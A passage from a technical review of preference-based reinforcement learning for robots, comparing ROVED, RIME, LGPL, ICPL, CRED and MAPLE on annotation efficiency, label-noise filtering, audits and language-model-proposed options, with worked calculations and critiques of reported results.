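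SURF and MRN, two other methods designed to need fewer answers, did worse than ROVED when given the same number of answers. ROVED also worked when Gemini-Pro replaced the annotator. On the few tasks that the researchers could afford to test, ROVED matched RL-VLM-F's performance using 10,000 Gemini-Pro queries, compared with RL-VLM-F's 20,000.

The savings grew when the researchers reused a fine-tuned embedding model on a related task. After training on opening a door, ROVED learned to open a drawer with 2,500 answers, 90 per cent fewer than PEBBLE's 25,000. The other transfer, from closing a window to opening it, saved at least 75 per cent. These figures exclude the answers used for the first task. In the PrefVLM experiments, closing a window took 1,000 answers and opening it then took 500, while PEBBLE needed 2,000 for each. The saving across both tasks was 62.5 per cent.

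### Who the "oracle" was

Ghosh and colleagues call the annotator an "oracle" and write that it may be a human or a vision-language model. The PrefVLM paper refers throughout to "human feedback". Neither paper reports any human participants, and neither is likely to have used any, because five PEBBLE runs on the drawer task alone would need 125,000 answers, or more than 100 hours of continuous work.

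ROVED closely follows the PEBBLE experiments, in which Lee and colleagues used a scripted annotator for all their benchmark results. ROVED's annotator was therefore almost certainly scripted too, except in the Gemini-Pro tests. The 50 to 80 per cent saving is in scripted answers, and nobody has measured how long people would take to compare the pairs that ROVED sends them.

Those pairs could be harder than average for a person. Two models conflict on them, in some cases because the trajectories are nearly equal. People would also make mistakes, which the filter does not catch because it checks only the machine's labels. In a test reported in *RIME*, five students with no background in robotics judged clips of a simulated robot learning to do a backflip. Nearly 40 per cent of their answers differed from those of a scripted annotator with an expert's reward function. RIME still learned the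 backflip from 100 such answers, but it filtered them, whereas ROVED would use a wrong answer to train both of its models.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether ROVED's efficiency comes mainly from choosing the right pairs for the annotator by choosing pairs at random instead. The random version did worse than the full system, but it still did reasonably well and could even beat PEBBLE with the same number of answers. They had found the same with PrefVLM.

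The random version therefore kept part of the gain over PEBBLE, and that part must come from something other than selection. It probably comes from the large supply of machine labels and an embedding model that improves as the annotator answers.

That leaves the gap between the random version and the full system, which cannot all be credited to selection because the two versions differed in two ways. In the random version, the annotator's pairs came from all recorded behaviour instead of the disputed pool, and the program stopped filtering the machine's labels, so more wrong labels reached the reward model. A fairer test would keep the filter and change only which pairs the annotator sees.

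Experiments with *RIME* suggest that the filtering could account for much of the gap. RIME cannot send disputed pairs to a person, so its thresholds can help only by removing or flipping labels. On a button-pressing task with 30 per cent of labels wrong, the success rate was 26 per cent without the thresholds, 35 per cent with only the upper one, 51 per cent with only the lower one, and 80 per cent with both. These are averages of five runs that varied widely, but the improvement is large and required no extra answers. But it depended on the errors being random, and an embedding model's errors may not be.

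### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose a robot is learning to open a door, and the embedding model gives high scores to images in which the gripper is close to the handle, whether or not the door has moved. It will often label hovering by the handle as better than opening the door and moving away. Neural networks learn simple patterns like this first, so the reward model picks up the mistake from the embedding model's labels and soon gives hovering a 90 per cent chance of being preferred. The divergence for such a label is 0.11, far below any threshold in the example above, so the program accepts the label and the annotator never sees the pair.

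The upper threshold can make this worse. If the embedding model labels one of these pairs correctly, its label conflicts with the reward model's prediction. If the reward model favors hovering by more than 6.9 points, the program flips the correct label to the wrong one. The filter measures only whether the two models agree, and the reward model was trained mostly on the embedding model's labels.

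The annotator's answers are the main protection against the machine's mistakes. They train the reward model and also change the embedding model, so one correction can affect the labels of many later pairs. But the annotator has to see some examples of a mistake to correct it, either among the first 250 queries or while the reward model still conflicts with the machine. Ghosh and colleagues tested the filter without any answers from the annotator and found no significant improvement over using the machine's labels unfiltered. They attribute this to the reward model learning from wrong labels and the filter then amplifying the errors.

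Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME's filter against errors of this sort. They trained three simulated robots to walk or run, using labels from a scripted annotator. In some runs they flipped labels at random. In others they flipped the labels of the pairs for which the reward model already gave the wrong answer its highest probabilities, since these errors were most likely to pass the filter. The table shows average final scores over five runs, where higher is better.

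| Robot | 30% wrong, random | 30% wrong, shared with the reward model | 40% wrong, random | 40% wrong, shared with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 550 | 120 | 217 |
| Half-cheetah | 473 | 408 | 309 | 26 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 85 | 102 | 79 |

Shared errors ruined the half-cheetah's training at an error rate of 40 per cent and the quadruped's at 30 per cent. They harmed the walker's training less than random errors did at every rate tested. Scores varied a good deal between runs, but the walker's result was consistent enough for Li and colleagues to conclude that how well the filter works depends on the task.

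They also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods that have no filter, across several kinds of systematic error. RIME came first in 6 per cent of cases with the half-cheetah, 37 per cent with the walker and 44 per cent with the quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first about 25 per cent of the time. So the filter seems to have helped somewhat with the walker and quadruped and hurt with the half-cheetah.

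Some systematic errors are fairly harmless. Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, judge pairs of images of a pole balancing on a cart. It was wrong on 46 per cent of the pairs, but the cart still learned to balance the pole, while the same rate of random errors made training fail completely. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked alike, where choosing the wrong one does little harm. In a harder football task, its mistakes again fell mostly on similar images, but the robot did not learn to score. These judgements came from a model that reads a prompt, so LIV's errors may follow a different pattern. Still, the comparison with random errors shows that the damage depends on which pairs the errors fall on as well as on the error rate.

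### Why the annotator's answers give a biased picture

The annotator's answers are a poor guide to how often ROVED's accepted labels are wrong, because the annotator sees mostly disputed pairs. Suppose a batch has 1,000 machine labels. The program accepts 800, of which 80 are wrong, and flags 200 as disputed, of which 120 are wrong. The annotator answers 100 of the disputed pairs and finds about 60 errors, and would find the same number whether none or half of the accepted labels were wrong. The machine's true error rate is 20 per cent for the whole batch and 10 per cent for the accepted labels, compared with 60 per cent for the pairs the annotator answered.

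Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, analysed this problem for any method that chooses which items to label. The chosen items no longer represent the whole collection, so averages over them are misleading. The remedy is to give each answer more weight the less likely its item was to be chosen. In the example, suppose the annotator also checks 40 of the 800 accepted labels, picked at random, and finds four errors. Each disputed answer stands for two pairs and each accepted one for 20, so the estimate is 60 × 2 + 4 × 20 = 200 errors in 1,000, the correct 20 per cent.

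The correction works only if every item has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, Farquhar and colleagues show, the estimate omits exactly the errors in the part that was never sampled. With no checks on accepted labels, the weighted total is 120 errors, or 12 per cent, which is 8 points too low because it omits the 80 wrong labels that the program accepted. ROVED has no such checks after its first 250 answers, which cover only the robot's earliest behaviour.

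The weights may not help ROVED train its reward model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved a simple linear model but made neural networks slightly worse in most of their tests. A neural network tends to fit its training data too closely, which makes its errors look smaller than they are. Active selection favours difficult items, which makes the errors look larger, so the two biases partly cancel out. The biases don't offset each other this way when measuring the accuracy of a finished set of labels, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights there.

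### A random audit

The simplest way to measure the errors that escape the filter is to show the annotator a random sample of accepted labels. If 20 of 200 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

and about twice this gives the usual 95 per cent margin, so the rate is 10 per cent, give or take about 4 points. Among 25,000 accepted labels, that means somewhere between 1,500 and 3,500 errors. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks.

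At three to five seconds per answer, 200 checks take 10 to 17 minutes. ROVED could reserve four of its 32 places in each round for them and finish the checks in 50 rounds. They would use only 4 per cent of the answer budget for the drawer task, but a fifth of it for closing a door. The reward model can also learn from these answers. The annotator should not see the machine's label beforehand, because people may go along with it.

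An audit counts disagreements between the machine and the annotator, some of which will be the annotator's own mistakes. If the annotator errs on 5 per cent of pairs at random, a measured disagreement rate of 10 per cent means that the machine was wrong on only about 5.6 per cent. The robot also produces new behaviour as it learns, so a sample from the first 50 rounds is a poor guide to labels from the last 50. A mistake on two nearly identical trajectories matters less than one on a success and a failure, so it helps to record how large each mistake was.

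Audits would also suit other systems that use a few answers to label many more cases. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* starts with a handful of labels and uses a pretrained video model to match recorded trajectories by how they look, and so generates labels for many more pairs. Auditing a random sample of the generated labels would show how often the matching goes wrong.

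An audit can also set the filter's threshold. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a procedure for any collection in which each item has a machine label and an uncertainty score. The user chooses a tolerable error rate for the whole collection, such as 5 per cent. An expert labels a random sample, and the program uses it to estimate, for each possible threshold, the error rate if every machine label with a score below that threshold were accepted. The program adds a margin for chance, chooses the highest threshold that stays within the tolerance, and sends every item above it to the expert. If a sample of 200 has eight errors below some threshold, the estimate is 4 per cent, but the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 6.3 per cent, so that threshold is too high. A lower threshold with five errors has an upper limit of 4.3 per cent, which is within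 the tolerance.

The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are bad. When a model is confident but wrong, the random checks reveal the error and the threshold falls, so the expert has to label more items. Candès and colleagues compare the procedure to risk-limiting audits, in which officials check election results by examining random ballots.

ROVED could not adopt this guarantee unchanged. The proof assumes a fixed collection and an expert who is always right, but ROVED adds pairs every round, its reward model keeps changing, and its annotator may make mistakes. The procedure could certify one batch at a time, but each batch has only 128 pairs, and a sample large enough to certify it would include most of them. Larger, less frequent batches would let the procedure sample a smaller share of each batch, but the reward model would go longer without new answers.

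## Language-Guided Preference Learning: a language model proposes the options

RL-VLM-F and ROVED draw their pairs from what the robot has done in training, and early on, little of that resembles what the person wants. A language model can instead propose the options from the person's description. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, tried this with Pupper, a small four-legged robot that had to move in ways that look happy, scared or excited.

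Language-Guided Preference Learning combines instructions with comparisons because each makes up for a weakness of the other. An instruction takes seconds to give, but few people know whether they want a trot or a pace, or at what speed. They can recognise a gait they like when they see it, but finding it through comparisons alone can take hundreds of questions.

### From an instruction to a gait

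Language-Guided Preference Learning, or LGPL, describes each behaviour with five numbers: the forward speed, the pitch (how far the body tilts up or down) and one number for each of three gaits, trotting, pacing and bounding. The researchers first train a single policy in simulation across the whole range of these numbers. The robot can then perform any combination without retraining between questions.

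The five numbers, written ω, also define the reward:

$$r_\omega(s,a) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \phi_j(s,a,\omega_j)$$

Each term φ compares one aspect of the robot's movement with its target. For pitch, φ is the squared difference between the actual and desired tilt. The weights α are fixed, so learning what the person wants means finding ω.

When a user types "Act happy", the software sends GPT-4 a prompt that casts it as an expert on dog behaviour and requests a velocity, a pitch and a foot contact pattern. The prompt includes examples from an expert that pair descriptions with these values, and it requests four outputs that are "diverse and accurate for the happy emotion". Each output is a candidate reward function because it specifies ω, which determines the reward. For "happy", GPT-4 produces trots and bounds at various speeds and pitches.

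The robot performs all four candidates and the user ranks them, which gives six pairwise comparisons. To get more training data, the software cuts each performance into short overlapping segments. This assumes that a user who preferred one performance to another would also prefer any segment of the first to any segment of the second. With performances of 100 steps and segments of 20, each pair becomes 80 × 80 = 6,400 comparisons. The added comparisons contain no new information about the user, and if the user misjudges a pair, all 6,400 repeat the error.

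The software then adjusts ω to make the ranking as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The robot uses the gait with the largest number, which does not have to be one of the four candidates. Its speed could, for example, fall between those of two candidates.

### What the four queries and the percentages mean

In simulation, an expert wrote down the correct ω for five emotions, and a scripted annotator ranked 4, 8 or 12 trajectories. The error is the mean squared difference between the learned ω and the expert's. Clark and colleagues report that LGPL's error was 53 per cent lower than that of preference learning with randomly chosen options, and 62 per cent lower than that of using the language model's ω directly. However, the errors they give are 0.223 for LGPL, 0.455 for random options and 0.821 for the language model alone, which are reductions of 51 and 73 per cent. The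 published 62 per cent therefore either comes from a different calculation or is a mistake.

"As few as four queries" means one ranking of four behaviours. Each PEBBLE query compares two behaviours, and a ranking of four covers six such pairs, so by that count LGPL used about six queries. PEBBLE often needs hundreds or thousands, but unlike LGPL, it does not start with a task reduced to five numbers and a policy trained for all of them. The random-options baseline had the same advantages as LGPL, so it is a fairer comparison. With only four trajectories to rank, that baseline often did worse than the language model alone. The researchers did not test active query selection, arguing that it helps little with so few answers.

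They also had the language model rank its own proposals, which only sometimes improved on its direct answer. In a video survey, 11 people rated how well each method's behaviour matched the intended emotion on a scale of 1 to 7. The self-ranked behaviours averaged 3.90, the direct answers 4.33, random options with preference learning 4.44 and LGPL 5.46. Participants preferred LGPL in about 76 per cent of comparisons. But they judged only the finished behaviour, and the script provided the rankings used to train it.

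A second study used rankings from only five real people. Each described two behaviours in their own words, such as "nervous" or "playful", and ranked four candidates for each method that learned from preferences. Across the ten behaviours, LGPL won 23 of its 30 comparisons with the three other methods (77 per cent). It averaged 5.5 out of 7, against 4.0 for random options and 4.2 for a version in which participants gave the language model further instructions after seeing the first attempt. Clark and colleagues report on their project page that one round of such instructions improved the behaviour only 40 per cent of the time.

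### Reward code chosen by watching videos

In LGPL, the language model only fills in five numbers in a reward that the researchers designed, whereas in *In-Context Preference Learning* (ICPL; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) it writes the whole reward program. ICPL gives GPT-4 the simulator's code and a description of the task, and GPT-4 writes six reward programs. A separate robot trains on each one. A person watches videos of the six robots and picks the best and the worst, and the software sends the programs behind those two back to GPT-4 with records of how their components changed during training. GPT-4 then writes six new programs.

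After five rounds, the person chooses among the five round winners. Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons and picking the worst of the remaining five takes four, so each round takes nine. The final choice takes another four, for a total of 5 × 9 + 4 = 49 comparisons. The person watches only 30 videos but waits several hours between rounds while new robots train.

With scripted choices, ICPL beat PEBBLE and two similar methods on seven of nine simulated tasks, even when those methods had 15,000 answers. All the methods solved the other two tasks. But much of ICPL's lead comes from GPT-4's ability to write reward code. When the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 programs with no feedback and kept the best, it scored 9.5 on a task in which a robot hand turns an object, compared with 13.2 for ICPL and 0.2 for PEBBLE with 15,000 answers. The scoring method also favours methods that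 produce many candidates, since ICPL's result is the best across all its programs, rounds and five repeated runs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this in the version published in 2026, and report that ICPL also beats the older methods on average scores.

Five volunteers then made the choices on five of the tasks. The researchers left out three tasks that GPT-4 solved without feedback and one in which people could not tell from the video whether a robot dog was following its commands.

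| Task | No feedback | Scripted choices | People's choices | Gain from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 | 55% |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 19% |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 | 1% |
| Shadow hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 | 13% |
| Allegro hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 | 1% |

The average gain from people's choices is about 18 per cent, but most of it comes from the quadcopter, and the other four tasks average about 9 per cent. The quadcopter's scores are close to zero, so a tiny difference becomes a large percentage, and repeated runs varied by far more than that difference.

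ICPL was more convincing on a task with no obvious score, making a simulated humanoid jump like a person. Most of the early programs produced a hop that began by lifting one leg. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback.

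*REvolve* (2024), which appeared a few months before ICPL, also uses human preferences to select among reward programs written by a language model, but treats selection as evolution. Later work has tried to reduce the waiting. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD, which refines reward code using recorded trajectories, without needing a training run for every round. But a person judging by video would still need a trained robot to watch. In *CLIFT* (2026), a vision-language model proposes several sets of step-by-step rewards for each recorded attempt by a humanoid robot. People compare a few attempts, and the software chooses the set for each attempt that best fits their answers. It then uses the chosen rewards to train one reward model for all the tasks.

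### CRED: options from competing hypotheses

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates options without a language model. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and begins with every combination of weights equally likely. For each question, the software samples many combinations from its current estimate, keeps a few that differ strongly, and plans the best trajectory for each. For a delivery robot, one trajectory might be the best route for somebody who mainly wants to avoid grass, and another the best for somebody who wants the shortest path. The software then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain.

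In some environments, people with different preferences make the same choice. If the shortest route is also fully paved, a person who avoids grass and one who wants speed will both take it. CRED therefore also searches over simulated environments, changing the road surfaces or moving objects on a table until the hypotheses lead to different behaviour. It has to search for trajectories in every environment it tries, and the researchers list the computation this takes as a limitation.

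The first version of *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) reported tests only in simulation. The 2026 version adds a study with 25 people, who each answered six questions per task with each of three methods. One of the two baselines showed random motions in random environments. The other showed the best behaviour under the current estimate, with some random actions mixed in. The table gives medians, and accuracy is the correlation between the learned and the correct rewards.

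| Measure | CRED | Random motions | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabletop task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, navigation task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| NASA-TLX workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's lead in accuracy was statistically significant except against random motions on the tabletop task. Its questions were probably easier because each option was a sensible way to reach the goal, while random motions did not have to reach it. The results suggest that informative questions need not be more tiring. But the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping a coffee cup away from electronics, so there would be a correct answer. The study therefore tested how well CRED recovers an assigned preference, and people working out their own preferences might find the questions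 harder.

### When every proposed gait is quick

A language model's proposals save effort because they cover only a small part of what the robot could do. If the person wants a behaviour outside that part, they cannot choose it.

Suppose the instruction is "act happy" and the language model proposes four trots, at 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 metres per second. Ana wants 0.9. Ben thinks a happy dog ambles, and wants 0.2. Both rank the slowest trot first and the fastest last, as would anyone else whose ideal speed is below 1.0. Because their rankings are identical, the software learns the same speed for both, which must be wrong for at least one of them. If the four trots had differed only in pitch, the ranking would not even have shown that Ben prefers slower ones.

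The fitted speed could also be wrong for Ana. If the reward falls with the square of the distance from the ideal speed, a person with a lower ideal will choose 0.9 over 1.1 more reliably. A perfect slowest-first ranking therefore fits best with the lowest speed the software allows. The ranking shows which direction the person's ideal lies in, but not how far away it is. ICPL has a different problem. It keeps the best program it has tried, so Ben would end up with the slowest trot on offer unless a later round produced something slower.

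Language models can add unrequested assumptions about speed to the rewards they write. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot that penalised moving faster than 1 metre per second, although the task had no such penalty. If all six of ICPL's first programs had contained that penalty, every video would have shown a slow walker. Yu and colleagues observed that their results depended on how varied the first programs were, and they list relying on the language model for that variety as a limitation.

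### Ways to widen the choice

The prompt can request more variety, as LGPL's does, but "diverse" and "accurate" can conflict. If the model associates happiness with speed, a slow gait will seem inaccurate. Reserving one of the four places for a gait drawn at random from the robot's whole range is more reliable. Suppose each proposal from the language model has a 2 per cent chance of being slow, and a third of the full range counts as slow. If the draws are independent, four proposals include at least one slow gait 8 per cent of the time, while three proposals and one random gait do so 37 per cent of the time. Over three rounds, these chances rise to 22 per cent and 75 per cent respectively.

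The drawback is that the random option will often be a gait nobody wants. Making every option random would go too far, since the baseline that did so had twice LGPL's error. CRED's method is a better way to choose that one option, because it picks behaviour that would be best for some plausible person and would look different from the other options. However, CRED can only vary the features its designer listed.

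A "none of these" answer would separate Ana from Ben directly. It can enter the choice formula as one more option with a fixed score c, the lowest reward the person would accept:

$$P(\text{none}) = \frac{e^c}{e^c + \sum_i e^{R_i}}$$

Suppose the reward is −10 times the squared distance from the ideal speed, and c is −1, so that anything within about 0.3 metres per second is acceptable. Ana would answer "none" 16 per cent of the time and Ben 98 per cent. If their preferences were equally likely at the start, a single "none" would raise the probability of Ben's to 86 per cent. The answer does not show whether the person wants something slower or faster, so the software should still collect the ranking. It would also have to learn c, because some people are harder to please. Neither LGPL nor ICPL offered "none" as an answer, so their studies cannot show how often people would use it. A rating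 of the final behaviour, as in the LGPL studies, can also show that the best option was still poor, but only after the questions are over.

People can also say what should change, rather than only choose among the options. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2025) let people respond to a trajectory with a comparative instruction, so Ben could say "slower". Participants in their studies rated this 23.9 per cent higher than preference-based learning, and it was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses a language model to work out which features a spoken or written correction refers to and how their weights should change.

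These results seem to conflict with LGPL's, where further instructions usually failed to improve the gait. This may be because "slower" refers to a single property, while a person trying to make a robot look more nervous may not know which properties to change. The language model can also misread a correction, so the person should see the changed behaviour before the software relies on it.

A last remedy is to keep the language model's proposed reward and learn a correction to it. *Residual Reward Models* combines the proposed reward with a second one, learned from comparisons, that can in principle cancel a mistaken speed limit. But the robot then uses the first answers to undo the proposal. On the walking tasks, the robot learned more slowly with the language model's reward than with a simple reward for keeping its torso upright, although the language model's reward was the best of three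 starting points on Meta-World.

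## MAPLE: a language model judges which questions a person can answer

In Language-Guided Preference Learning, users had to rank all four gaits even if two looked the same to them. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) lets people skip a question and uses a language model to predict which questions they would skip. Earlier in the process, a language model also turns the person's instruction into a prior over rewards, which comparisons then refine. The paper first appeared in December 2024 and covers two simulated tasks, planning car routes on real road maps and moving a robot around a small household grid.

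### From an instruction to a prior

Like CRED, MAPLE treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. The features have plain-language names, such as safety, scenery and speed, and a separate program scores each trajectory on each one. The weights can represent the preferences of a driver who asks for a safe route with few turns and says that driving time doesn't matter.

The software gives the language model the task, the list of features, the driver's request and a few examples of instructions paired with weights. The model replies with a full set of weights. Repeating the prompt produces somewhat different replies, and the prior depends on how close a set of weights, w, is to them:

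$$P(w) \propto e^{-\beta d(w)}$$

In this formula, d(w) is the average distance from w to the replies, and β controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. If β is 5, weights at an average distance of 0.2 start out about seven times as probable as weights at 0.6. All weights start with a probability above zero, so the driver's answers can still override the language model's replies.

Mahmud and colleagues also tried having the model give a minimum and maximum for each weight and ruling out values outside that range. This method could not correct a mistaken limit, and it did worse on both tasks.

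The distance formula represents ambiguous instructions poorly. Suppose the instruction asks for an easy route for a new driver, and half the replies put most weight on safety while the other half put most weight on speed. With straight-line distance, a compromise halfway between the two groups has the same average distance to the replies as either group does. The prior therefore makes the compromise as likely as either group's weights, even though none of the replies gave those weights.

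Instructions also leave things out, but MAPLE's language model has to give a number even for features the driver never mentioned. *Asking Smarter Questions* instead uses a prior that is flat on the weights the person left unspecified and tight on the rest, so the questions with the highest information gain are mostly about the unspecified weights. *APRICOT* combines a language model with active questions in a similar way, but starts from a few demonstrations. It asks questions because several preferences can explain the same demonstration.

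For each comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories, and MAPLE uses the choice to update the weights through the Bradley–Terry formula. The person can also explain the choice, for example by saying "A looks safer". MAPLE gives this explanation to the language model along with the original instruction, which changes the prior. The person can also comment on how hard the question was, and MAPLE uses that comment only in the filter that chooses later questions.

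### How the filter works

The software scores every unused pair of stored trajectories and ranks the pairs from most to least useful. It then goes through the top K pairs in order, with K set to ten in the experiments. For each pair, it gives the language model the person's earlier comments on difficulty and prompts the model to judge whether this person could answer. The person sees the first pair that the model accepts. If the model rejects all ten, the person sees the top-ranked pair.

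Let a be the share of candidate questions that the person can answer. Y₁ is the chance that the model accepts an answerable question, and Y₀ the chance that it rejects an unanswerable one. The chance that it rejects any given candidate is

$$r = a(1-Y_1) + (1-a)Y_0$$

The person gets an answerable question from the top of the list with probability aY₁. The second candidate succeeds with probability raY₁, because the model must first have rejected the one above it. Adding up all K candidates gives

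$$P(\text{answerable}) = aY_1\,\frac{1-r^K}{1-r}$$

On the route task, the person could answer 43 per cent of the top-ranked questions. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro accepted 72 per cent of answerable questions and rejected 62 per cent of unanswerable ones. So r is 0.43 × 0.28 + 0.57 × 0.62, or about 0.47. With ten candidates, r^K is already below 0.001 and can be ignored. The formula then becomes the share of accepted questions that are answerable:

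$$\frac{aY_1}{aY_1 + (1-a)(1-Y_0)} = \frac{0.310}{0.310 + 0.217} \approx 0.59$$

Mahmud and colleagues measured 0.58, compared with 0.43 without the filter. Over 30 questions, that means about 17 answers instead of 13.

With many candidates, the filter helps only if Y₁ + Y₀ is greater than 1, meaning the model accepts answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Deciding by coin toss would give a sum of exactly 1. The small model Mistral-7B scored 0.95 on the route task and 0.94 on the household task, so filtering with it would have been slightly worse than not filtering. Gemini-1.5-Pro had the highest sum on both tasks, and the researchers chose it for the filter.

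But the highest sum does not always give the most answerable questions. The first two columns below are the rates Mahmud and colleagues measured on the route task, using 500 questions. The other two are calculated from their formulas, assuming 43 per cent of candidates are answerable and K is large.

| Model | Accepts answerable | Rejects unanswerable | Question shown is answerable | Question shown is the highest-ranked answerable one |
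|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 43% | 43% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 72% | 62% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 84% | 67% | 35% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 78% | 50% | 54% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 56% | 45% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 65% | 30% | 41% | 34% |

GPT-4o is the strictest filter. The questions it passed to the person would be the most answerable, but it would reject more than half of the questions they could have answered, including many near the top of the list. Whether these rejections matter depends on how good the ranking is.

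### A ranking that favours hard questions

The person could answer 64 per cent of all questions on the route task, but only 43 per cent of the top-ranked ones. On the household task, the shares were 46 per cent and about 20 per cent. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that their ranking rule tends to choose harder questions.

The rule is the variation ratio, which is one minus the probability of the most likely answer. The usual method averages the predictions of all the candidate rewards and then calculates this number once. In the formula printed in the paper, each candidate reward gets its own number and the average comes afterwards:

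$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\,1 - \max\big(P(A \text{ over } B \mid w),\; P(B \text{ over } A \mid w)\big)\right]$$

The order makes a large difference. The table applies both versions to the three questions used earlier to explain information gain, with "fast" and "careful" as the candidate rewards.

| Chance of answer A under "fast" / "careful" | Information gain (bits) | Variation ratio, averaging first | Variation ratio, as printed |
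|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule as printed measures how uncertain the answer is under each candidate reward separately, but not whether the candidates predict different answers. It ranks highest the question whose answer would be a guess under either reward, and it gives the only informative question the same score as the one whose answer is the same under both.

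MAPLE's printed rule gives a higher score to a question the person can only guess at than to an informative one. Volume removal has a milder version of this fault, because it scores the two equally. On an ideal question, every candidate reward predicts the answer with certainty, but half predict A and half predict B. The printed rule gives that question 0, the lowest possible score, and gives a question comparing two identical trajectories 0.5, the highest.

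The printed formula may be a mistake, and the researchers' program may have averaged first, but that version still gives the pure guess a top score. Subtracting the printed score from the usual score would work better. The differences for these three questions are 0.40, 0 and 0, so the informative question ranks first.

Either version could explain why so many top-ranked questions were unanswerable. The simulated person could not answer when two routes were too close on the two features that mattered most to them. Such routes get similar scores under any weights similar to the person's own, so the predicted answer is near 50–50 and the pair ranks higher. The filter, which then has to remove these pairs, did not fully make up for the ranking. With both in use, 58 per cent of the questions were answerable, compared with 64 per cent if questions had been chosen at random.

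Even without a language model, ranking by information gain would have placed many of these pairs lower. Mahmud and colleagues note that other ranking rules could be used, but all their filter tests used the variation ratio. The tests don't show how much the filter would help with a better ranking rule. The filter could still help, because information gain relies on a general formula for how people choose, while a language model can learn from a person's comments what that person finds difficult.

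### Results on two simulated tasks

The route task used OpenStreetMap maps of the United States and ten features, such as safety, scenery and nearby charging stations. In the household task, a robot moved around a 12 × 14 grid, with features that included keeping away from furniture and not putting plates on the floor. The baseline was B-REX, which learns weights from comparisons alone. To test the effect of language separately, the researchers turned the filter off and chose questions at random.

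The table shows results after five comparisons, with instructions in everyday language. Accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons that the learned weights predict correctly. Extra cost is how much worse the robot or planner behaves than it would with the true weights.

| Method | Routes: accuracy | Routes: extra cost | Household: accuracy | Household: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-REX | 79% | 0.66 | 82% | 1.40 |
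| MAPLE with Mistral-7B | 85% | 0.34 | 92% | 0.67 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 88% | 0.22 | 87% | 0.89 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 0.29 | 83% | 3.90 |
| MAPLE with Gemini-1.5-Pro | 86% | 0.26 | 87% | 1.00 |
| MAPLE with Mistral-Large-2 | 85% | 0.27 | 85% | 0.55 |

Every language model beat the baseline on routes. On the household task, GPT-4o-mini's extra cost was almost three times that of B-REX, although their accuracy was about the same. Mahmud and colleagues traced this to a few instructions for which GPT-4o-mini produced badly wrong weights. Mistral-7B had the best household accuracy despite failing as a filter, so a model can be good at turning instructions into weights but bad at judging which questions a person can answer.

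On the route task, the instruction alone did better than B-REX with ten comparisons, though B-REX came close to MAPLE's accuracy with more comparisons. The researchers also measured the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. On the route task, the angle barely changed as MAPLE received comparisons, and on the household task, language also affected it more than comparisons did. They conclude that language set most of the direction of the weights and that comparisons mainly adjusted their size.

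The direction of the weights matters more to the driver than their size. Doubling every weight makes the predicted answers more certain, but a planner that picks the highest-scoring route will still pick the same one. If comparisons change only the size of the weights, they don't change the route. Most of the effort saved on the route task therefore came from the instruction, and the comparisons did little to correct the language model when it had the direction wrong.

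The instructions in the test were unusually informative because the researchers generated them from the true weights. A typical instruction gave the importance of safety, scenery, speed and time in turn. A second set included the same information in a chatty account of, for example, a weekend drive with the family. Real drivers, however, may forget to mention something they care about until they see a route that lacks it.

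With the filter on, MAPLE was the most accurate method on both tasks. Its lead was clear on the route task but small on the household task, where the filter added only one to three answers in 30 questions because so few of the top-ranked questions were answerable.

All the people in these experiments were simulated. The paper's claim to improve "humans' ability to answer queries" refers to a program that skipped questions according to a fixed rule. On the household task, the program also explained its choices by naming the feature that influenced them most. These explanations gave MAPLE information that B-REX never received and that a person would need time to provide. Mahmud and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

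### The trade-offs a filter can hide

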